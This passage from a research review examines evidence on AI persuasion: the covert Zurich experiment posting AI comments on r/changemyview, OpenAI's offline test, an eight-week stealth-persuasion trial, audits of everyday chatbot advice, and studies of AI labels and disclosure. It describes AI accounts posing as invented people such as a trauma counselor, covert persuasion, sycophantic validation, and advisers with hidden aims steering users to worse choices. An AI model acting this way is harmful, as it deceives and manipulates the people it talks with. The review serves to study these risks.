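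A newsletter could also send each subscriber a different version. A model could write thousands of them cheaply, but the experiments give little reason to expect these versions to change many more opinions than one good essay. Outsiders would also find it harder to check what the model was telling people, a problem Matz and colleagues warn about for personalized messages in general.

The evidence is weakest on personalization that draws on long-term use. Most of these experiments gave a model a few facts about a stranger and one attempt to persuade them. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can store what users tell them over months, including worries and plans that surveys don't cover. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines memory-based personalization over time, but for personal advice rather than political persuasion. If such memories make a model much more persuasive, they will add to the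 influence of the assistant that has them, but not to that of a column by the same model unless its readers also talk with it.

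## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Almost all the evidence on persuasion by language models, including the evidence on personalization, comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study. One large exception ran from November 2024 to March 2025, when a team that had planned its study at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling the forum's members, its volunteer moderators or Reddit. The team reported that the models changed people's views three to six times as often as human commenters did. That figure became well known, but the comparison behind it has flaws, and the models' true advantage was probably smaller.

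### The forum and the delta

Nearly four million people belong to r/changemyview. A member posts an opinion they hold but accept may be flawed, and other members try to change their mind. Under the forum's rules, every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster acknowledges it publicly by replying with a delta (Δ).

A delta doesn't always mean someone has changed sides. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older discussions on the forum, distinguishes full reversals from modifications, where posters qualify their view, and from concessions, where they only acknowledge a good point. In an example from the Zurich team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, a poster argues that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. The poster gives one delta to a commenter who raised considerations the poster had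 ignored, and another to a commenter who suggested raising every teacher's pay. They don't clearly abandon the original view in either case.

A delta rate is therefore different from the persuasive effect in a standard experiment, because nobody measures how far the poster's opinion moved and there is no control group. An 18% delta rate means that 18% of comments got at least an acknowledgment from the poster. The share of posters who changed sides is probably lower.

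### What the team did

The team's software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events. It then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalized.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
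- **Community style.** The reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

In the first two conditions, the team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all leading models in 2024. For each post, the software generated 16 replies and an AI judge chose the best. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and the team posted it from one of its accounts between ten minutes and three hours after the original post.

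The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team discarded the posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalization made no detectable difference. Personalized comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but if the three groups were about equal in size, the interval runs from about 7 points in favor of the generic comments to about 10 in favor of the personalized ones. The experiment was too small to rule out a considerable benefit, or to detect one as small as that in the Levers study. Personalization may also have had little to add, since posters explain their reasoning in the post and every model could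 read it.

The community-style comments did worse than the generic ones by about 8 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 15. Training a model on successful comments therefore did not help and may have made its comments less persuasive. That fits the Levers study, where training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no detectable effect. But the community-style comments all came from GPT-4o, while the generic ones came from three models, so the choice of model could also explain the gap.

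### Why the published counts differ

Sources give different totals for the experiment. The 1,061 posts in the team's draft are an interim count, because the team wrote it while the experiment was still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, and the moderators' figure of about 1,700 comments is probably the same total, rounded. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, using an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The archive is smaller than The Decoder's total, probably because some comments were no longer available.

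The number of accounts varies because some counts leave out those that were "shadow-banned", meaning the holder could still use the forum but nobody else could see their posts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers said they had started with 34 accounts and 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks. That left 13, the number on the moderators' public list. Jaidka and Ahmed found comments from 33 accounts in the archive, so the archive evidently includes most of the hidden ones.

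The bans also qualify one of the team's conclusions. In its draft, the team points out that no member of the forum ever suggested that an AI had written the comments, and warns that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The members may not have noticed, but most of the accounts lasted less than two weeks. The bans don't show that anyone recognized the writing as AI, because platforms also block new accounts for behaving like spammers.

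### Whether the models' lead is real

The team randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but it could not randomly assign them to human commenters, who choose which posts to answer. The comparison between AI and humans is therefore much weaker than the comparisons among the AI conditions.

One problem is that the team calculated the human rate by pooling direct replies from across the forum. Suppose one post gets 95 human replies and another gets 5, and each poster awards one delta. The human rate is then 2 deltas for 100 replies, or 2%. But a person of average skill who left one comment on each post would have a 1-in-95 chance of a delta on the first and a 1-in-5 chance on the second, which averages more than 10%. This person would seem five times as persuasive as the average commenter despite being no better at arguing.

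The AI accounts commented in this way, about once per post, while the human rate gives most weight to the busiest posts. *Change My View?* uses an archive of 3,051 discussions from the forum, which average 96 comments each, including replies to replies. It is impossible to say how much of the models' lead comes from this difference in weighting without knowing how replies and deltas were spread across posts. The team could have avoided the problem by comparing each AI comment with the human replies to the same post.

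The missing posts could also make the models look more persuasive than they were, because people who got nothing out of a discussion may be more likely to delete their post than people whose views changed. In the worst case, none of the missing posts produced a delta. If they were also spread evenly across the conditions, the rate would be about 8% for personalized and generic comments and 4% for community-style ones. The 8% is still three times the human rate, but the 4% is close enough to the human rate that chance could explain the difference.

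The Decoder's totals suggest that the worst case may not be far from the truth. A total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments gives an overall rate of 7.7%, about half the average of the team's three rates. This probably underestimates the models' persuasiveness, because the total likely includes comments that nobody could see. The human rate might also be lower if it included posts that people later deleted.

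A rate of 8% would undermine the team's most striking claim, that its personalized comments did better than 99% of the forum's users. The team compared its comments' delta rates with those of everyone who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and with those of "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The personalized comments, at 18%, were in the 99th percentile of all these users and the 98th percentile of experts. The community-style comments, at 9%, were only in the 88th and 75th. A model with a rate of 8% would therefore still beat most of these users, but more than a quarter of the experts would beat the model.

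Several other features of the experiment probably did not create the models' lead. Posters on the forum ask to be challenged, and a delta is easy to give, but both of these raise the rate for human comments as well as AI ones. They could favor the models only indirectly, for example if a longer reply is more likely to contain at least one point that a poster would reward with a delta out of politeness. The models' speed is also an unlikely explanation, because the team found similar results after allowing for how soon each comment appeared.

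The comparison may even understate the AI accounts' lead, for two reasons. The team credited a human comment with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the exchange that followed, while the AI accounts rarely commented twice in the same discussion and so had fewer chances to follow up. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) also points out that some of the supposedly human commenters may have been using AI, which would probably have raised the human rate.

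The models probably earned deltas more often than a typical commenter, but nobody can say by how much. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits laboratory experiments, in which AI is more persuasive than most people. This agreement is some evidence that the laboratory results don't occur only because participants are paid.

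The forum is still a poor guide to how a column would do, because a columnist's readers have not asked anyone to change their minds. A delta also records only the poster's reaction, whereas a column is written for onlookers. The team's accounts collected more than 10,000 "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, which depends on other users' votes. Onlookers therefore seem to have liked the comments, but the team did not measure whether the onlookers' opinions changed. The experiment also did not test whether an AI can attract attention, because the accounts replied to people who were waiting for replies, and posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets around 7,000.

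### Invented identities

The results are hard to apply to an openly AI-written column, mainly because the models often wrote under false identities, which an AI writing under its own name could not do. The moderators' announcement, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), includes among its examples a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder describes another comment, which argued against a ban on paid surrogacy and was written as if by a former surrogate mother.

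Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common such claims were. They had a Llama model label each of the 1,532 comments, which had a median length of 226 words:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with the poster or correction of a premise | 93% |
| Appeal to outside sources, such as research or laws | 75% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 73% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 65% |
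| Personal, professional or social identity claimed by the writer | 43% |
| Appeal to formal credentials | 4% |

Most of the comments disagreed with the poster, conceded something and cited outside evidence. The frequent citations fit the finding from laboratory studies that models persuade largely by supplying information, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not count claims or check whether the sources were real.

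The 43% includes mundane claims as well as shocking ones. In one comment, the supposed writer works in tech and has met construction workers who understand social issues better than most political analysts. The model's labels are approximate, but Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of its decisions on identity claims and found no systematic errors.

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for eight patterns that encourage faulty reasoning. In 44% of comments, a vivid example stood in for evidence about how common something is. Confirmation bias appeared in 24% of comments, which made it the fifth most common pattern, although they describe it as especially prevalent. They conclude that the AI comments relied on claims of authority far more than human comments on the forum do. That comparison uses figures from earlier studies, and they acknowledge that a comparison with human comments from the same discussions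 is still needed.

The invented identities probably weren't limited to the personalized condition, as The Decoder suggests they were. Only about a third of the posts should have been in that condition, so it cannot account for all of the 43% unless the labels are badly wrong. The generic comments may therefore have had the same unfair advantage as the personalized ones.

The size of the advantage is unclear because the archive doesn't record which condition a comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not study which comments earned deltas. A rough calculation suggests that invented identities are unlikely to explain the whole lead over human comments. The delta rate averaged 14.6% across the three conditions. If the 57% of comments without a claimed identity had matched the human rate of 2.7%, the other 43% would have needed a rate of about 30%, eleven times the human rate. That is possible,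 since a personal story can be moving and is hard to dispute, but human commenters tell personal stories too, and some of those are presumably also untrue.

### OpenAI's offline test

OpenAI had also used r/changemyview to test its models, but without deceiving anyone. Its *o3-mini system card*, a safety report published in 2025, describes the method. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

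The replies by GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning that a randomly chosen AI reply had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI concluded that the models argued well but were not clearly superhuman. It would have expected clearly superhuman models to score well above the 95th percentile.

These percentiles are not comparable with the Zurich team's, because OpenAI compared individual replies, while the Zurich team compared an average success rate with the success rates of individual people. A writer whose replies usually beat a random human reply might still rank below many of the forum's best commenters.

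OpenAI's test avoids some of the problems with the Zurich experiment. Busy discussions could not lower the human score, deleted posts could not distort the result, and the human replies were already known to be persuasive. But the evaluators did not necessarily hold the opinion in the post, and they rated how persuasive a reply seemed, a measure only loosely related to whether the reply changes anyone's mind. The two tests have different weaknesses, but both suggest that models from 2024 could write more persuasive replies than most of the forum's members.

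### The dispute and its aftermath

The University of Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers ran the study without informing participants and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

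The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They asked for a public apology, a review of how the study was approved, and a requirement that researchers get moderators' permission in future. They also wanted the results to stay unpublished. They objected to the invented identities and to the profiling of members from their posting histories. They said the university had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the ethics committee again.

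The researchers also made false claims in their instructions to the model that guessed posters' traits. They wrote that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to the instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, so only a covert test could show what a malicious group might achieve. They added that posters on this forum invite counterarguments and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They also said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report of a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities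 should be killed.

The moderators replied that the experiment had shown nothing new, and they cited OpenAI's test as proof that researchers could study persuasion on the forum ethically. OpenAI's method deceived nobody, but it could not show whether a reply changed the mind of the person who held the opinion. A study with consent could have shown this, though the participants would have known about it. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers who ask first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

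The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin. But it also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators made the matter public on April 26, 2025.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Lee said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands, but did not specify them. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst violation of ethics in internet research she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum could not serve its purpose if members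 no longer trusted that they were talking with people. One of the experiment's researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They withdrew public access to their draft, although Retraction Watch kept a copy, and issued a "full and deeply felt apology", quoted in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The decision not to publish respected the moderators' wishes but left outsiders without the data they would need to correct the comparison with human commenters.

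It was unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards. Yet the draft cited the university's ethics approval, and the university had issued the warning to the principal investigator. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Reddit has since improved its automated tools for detecting such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

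## Influence through ordinary conversations with users

The people who posted on r/changemyview had asked strangers to challenge their views. Most people who open ChatGPT or Claude want something else, such as a recipe or help with a cover letter, and any effect on their opinions is a by-product. A model's existing influence therefore depends on how often these conversations touch on a disputed subject, and on how much they change people's opinions when they do.

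### What people ask chatbots about

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay for it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on December 3, 2026. In February the figure was 900 million. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five Google searches. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made this comparison. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots.

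Most of this use has little to do with politics. Practical advice is the most common request, at 28.1% of the total, according to OpenAI data described in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). About one message in five seeks information, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten, while the share about politics rose and fell with the news.

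In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. The definition was broad enough to include asking how a government benefit works or having a chatbot draft a complaint to a public agency. Users asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they stated an opinion. Zu warns that the sample is not representative, because it comes from people who agreed to share their conversations or chose to publish them. The share of political conversations also varied several-fold between platforms.

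In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. If 3.9% of those messages were political, that would be roughly 700 million political messages a week, or an average of only one per user. Many of those would concern forms and procedures rather than questions on which a chatbot might change someone's mind.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Experiments that assign people to argue with a chatbot can't show how much it influences them when politics comes up this rarely. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered experiment that does. Kalla, who had also worked on the comparison between chatbots and a campaign ad, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

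- **Stealth persuasion.** For eight weeks, participants used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view that the participant had held at the start, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them.
- **Overt persuasion.** Participants used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation in which the AI plainly tried to change their view of the policy.
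- **Control.** Participants used only the unmodified chatbot.

Kalla measured attitudes in standard deviations and also asked a yes-or-no question about the policy, for which the result is a share of people:

| Treatment | Change in attitude | Change on the yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

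Measured in standard deviations, eight weeks of stealth persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation. The overt conversation's effect was close to the 20-point increase in support for in-state tuition that chatbots produced in the earlier comparison with an ad, so nothing suggests that Kalla's participants were unusually hard to persuade.

The stealth effect is so small that chance could easily explain it. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple two-group comparison has a standard error of about 0.044 SD, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's first ratings would narrow the interval, but it would still include zero unless those ratings correlated almost perfectly with the final ones (above about 0.92). The data do rule out a large effect, since even the top of the wider interval is only a third of the effect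 of one overt conversation.

The effect was small either because the policy seldom came up or because the chatbot's arguments did little when it did. The average fits both explanations. It would be 0.034 SD if the policy came up with one participant in ten and the conversation moved each of them by 0.34 SD, or if the policy came up with everyone and the conversation moved each of them by 0.034 SD. Firm opinions can't be the reason for the small effect, since one overt conversation was enough to change many people's answers.

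The figures on ordinary use suggest that the rarity of political messages is a large part of the answer. At one political message a week, a typical user would send eight in eight weeks, across all political subjects. Participants in the Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues discussed a single issue for an average of seven turns, in about nine minutes. One conversation with an overt persuader may therefore contain more discussion of a policy than months of ordinary use. A stealth persuader also has to answer whatever the user asked, which leaves less room for the facts and evidence that make models persuasive.

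Part of the gap may come from timing. If Kalla's participants answered soon after the overt conversation, its effect had little time to fade, while some of the stealth group's conversations were weeks old. But timing is unlikely to explain all of it. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the Levers study, where about 40% remained after a month, it would still be about four times the stealth effect.

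Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. This weakens the view that private conversations already give models great influence. Users do pay attention to chatbots, but only on subjects they raise themselves.

A small effect could still matter if it were real and a chatbot had enough users. Kalla's chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company or a misaligned model with a political aim would push everyone the same way. If a chatbot shifted support for a policy by one percentage point among half of American adults, national support would shift by half a point, enough to decide a very close vote. But no single chatbot is likely to have that many users, and the one-point effect may be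 due to chance.

### Influence that nobody ordered

Kalla's experiment measures the effect of instructing a chatbot to persuade. It can't measure any influence an ordinary chatbot has, because the control group used one. If that chatbot leaned towards one side of the policy, the comparison would not show how far the leaning had moved people.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in everyday advice. They turned each of 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, simple explanations, politics and mental health, into a question for a chatbot. Language models played both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations. The simulated users responded in 15 styles, such as asking for facts, arguing back and venting. Five models played the assistant, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant had minimal instructions in one set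 of conversations and was told to be as persuasive as possible in another.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five assistants, then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it labeled from assistants with minimal instructions, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. These were the rates for three of the techniques:

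| Technique | Human comments | Models with minimal instructions | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal (giving reasons) | 23% | 69% | 77% |
| Framing (stressing some aspects over others) | 5% | 34% | 53% |
| Reflective thinking (prompting people to think it through) | 3% | 21% | 4% |

The near-universal rate for models is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is broad enough to include encouraging someone and giving reasons for an answer. A good explanation of almost anything would count. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, which are more likely to include at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. No real users took part, so the audit could not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

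The last row of the table suggests that ordinary advice differs from deliberate persuasion. Models with minimal instructions prompted the user to think the question through in about a fifth of their replies. When told to persuade, they almost never did this and used framing much more. Experiments on deliberate persuasion are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a chatbot influences people when it hasn't been told to persuade them.

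A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends on the direction of its influence as well as the strength. If its answers nudge one user towards higher taxes and the next towards lower ones, overall opinion stays about the same. Influence that nobody instructed the chatbot to exert would shift overall opinion only if its answers leaned consistently to one side, and the audit did not test for that.

Chatbots may often favour what the user already thinks. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, cites a study in which sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree too readily, validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did. Users also trusted these chatbots more. The agenda warns that such agreement can entrench beliefs and make people less responsive to contrary evidence. A standard experiment could miss this influence, because a person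 who becomes more certain of the same opinion may give the same rating before and after. Sycophancy would also hinder anyone trying to use a chatbot to change people's minds, since a chatbot can't keep agreeing with a user while arguing against their view.

### Advice before the 2026 midterms

Elections are one of the times when users raise politics themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, depending on how the survey question is asked. Even the lower figure is around 20 million people. These figures may not count AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they come across at least sometimes.

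Researchers were already concerned about this influence in 2024, when Potter and colleagues published a paper on the political leanings of language models and their effect on voters. *Hidden Persuaders* is cited by CITP Blog as evidence that talking with a chatbot may sway people's opinions. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and they had less access to users' earlier conversations.

The Princeton researchers therefore tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of questions, including ones about the candidates' positions, the effect of tariffs, and how someone worried about the cost of living should vote. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from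 Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated how far each answer favored either party, on a scale from −3 to +3. The judges did not know which answers ChatGPT had given with memory on.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, however, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

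These results are preliminary and describe ChatGPT's answers, not voters' opinions. A slant of a tenth of a point is unlikely to change many votes. The slant also ran in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so it would do more to confirm existing loyalties than to help either party. This pattern fits the research on sycophancy better than the idea that ChatGPT has its own political agenda. The audit compared answers with and without memory, so it offers little evidence on whether ChatGPT favors one party in all its answers.

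News coverage before the election was more worrying. McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. This does not necessarily contradict the Princeton result, which concerns one product and a fixed set of questions. According to CITP Blog, six chatbots made voter guides with serious errors in a Washington Post test, and chatbots have sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates. Errors like these can affect a vote without any persuasion, because a voter who receives the wrong information about who is running may choose differently while holding the same opinions.

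Voting advice is also an exception to Kalla's argument. A chatbot can't force people to discuss an election, but millions of people ask chatbots about one in the weeks before it. Someone who changed a chatbot's instructions for those weeks would have far more opportunities to persuade than Kalla's chatbot had with one economic policy. Journalists and researchers were testing chatbots closely at the time, so they might well have noticed a strong and consistent slant, but a slight one, created by emphasizing some facts over others, would be much harder to spot.

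### Longer periods and less settled questions

People use chatbots for years, so an effect that is tiny after eight weeks might grow. If it kept growing at the same rate, the effect of stealth persuasion would reach 0.22 SD after a year and match that of the single overt conversation after about 20 months.

That is unlikely, because the effects fade. Suppose that each week of stealth persuasion adds the same amount, that 60% of this disappears within a month, as in the Levers study, and that the rest keeps fading at the same rate. The total would reach about four-fifths of its maximum by the eighth week and level off at about 0.04 SD. The true path probably lies between these two projections, because some of the effect of a conversation lasts for many months and could accumulate. Both projections start from an estimated effect whose true value may be zero.

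Testing a single economic policy is narrow in another way, because a chatbot that argues only about that policy has to wait for it to come up. A chatbot with a general outlook, such as the view that governments usually make things worse, could express it whenever a user mentioned taxes, schools or health insurance. It would have many more chances to influence people, and its arguments on different subjects might reinforce each other. Kalla's chatbot was also new to its users. People may place more trust in an assistant they have relied on for years, though they may also be quicker to notice if it starts to argue with them.

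The strongest reason to expect larger effects elsewhere comes from decisions on which people have no settled view. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options for each decision to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and the third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

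The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

This result helps to explain Kalla's. The advisers' aim was hidden, as in stealth persuasion, but every participant consulted them about the decision the advisers were trying to influence. Persuasion with a hidden aim can evidently still have a large effect when the subject is certain to come up. The comparison is imperfect, since people change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar fitness tracker than about economic policy, and the participants were responding to scenarios, not spending their own money. But users ask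 for practical advice far more often than they discuss politics. If a deployed model had a hidden aim, it would probably influence what its users buy and how they handle their personal problems more than how they vote.

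## How people respond when an AI speaks in public

Readers of an AI's column or newsletter would know that its author was not human, which most participants in the assault-weapons experiment by Bai and colleagues did not know. If people discount opinions they know come from an AI, experiments of that kind overstate how persuasive a column could be.

### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive to 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers had GPT-4o write the messages in June 2024 and corrected its factual errors. They told one randomly chosen group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that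 it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

Support for the policies rose by 9.7 scale points on average, and the label made little difference:

| Comparison | Difference in final support (scale points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label, compared with no label | +0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| AI label, compared with human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |

The comparison with no label matters most for laws that require AI labels. For a newspaper column, the comparison with a human expert is more relevant, because a human would otherwise write the column. A human expert would gain ten points, and the data are compatible with an AI author gaining the same number or nearly three fewer.

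Participants noticed the labels, and about 95% of those shown the AI label and 89% of those shown the human label believed what it said about the author. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it. The one exception was among older participants, who responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. This result only just remains statistically significant after correcting for testing several characteristics, but it could matter for a newspaper with older readers.

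Earlier studies gave reasons to expect a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 research survey, describes experiments in which people rated an AI source as less competent, or judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Much of this evidence concerns what people think of a message rather than whether it changes their opinion of a policy.

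Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label would therefore probably reduce an AI columnist's influence most when readers had to take its word for something, such as a claim of personal experience. The undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview often relied on such claims.

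Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that were easy to accept from any author. The messages relied on evidence, they covered subjects on which few people have firm views, and the label described the AI as an expert. They also didn't name the model, whereas a real column would have a byline with a reputation attached. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. A model that readers associate with one party may therefore be less persuasive than an anonymous "expert AI".

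### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Telling people what an AI is trying to do has a larger effect than telling them that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two in late July 2026, a week before European Union rules began to require that chatbots identify themselves as AI. They recruited 1,500 UK adults to talk with a chatbot, presented as outreach from a campaign, about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade through facts and to hide that goal. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the disclosure on the participant's screen varied:

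| Disclosure | Average movement towards the chatbot's position (scale points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Participants who saw the instructions stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure. They also reported arguing back more, and thought the chatbot more manipulative than those who saw only the label did. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for it.

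The label failed partly because it gave people information they already had. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group recognized that they had talked with an AI, and about 30% of those who saw no label later "remembered" one. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the participants who read an unlabeled message thought an AI had written it, so the label gave many people new information, yet it still made no detectable difference.

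Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on a theory from consumer research that people resist persuasion when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. Knowing only that an AI wrote a message gives a reader no particular reason to doubt its evidence, but knowing that the AI was instructed to argue for one side is a reason to ask what it left out.

The disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which might make anyone suspicious, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that revelation from the effect of knowing the goal. But a warning that didn't mention concealment has since had a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a few sentences before a conversation, explaining that language models make mistakes, that people can prompt them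 to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the movement towards the AI's position by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The general warning reduced this movement by a modest 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, where the interval just includes zero. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which could be due to chance.

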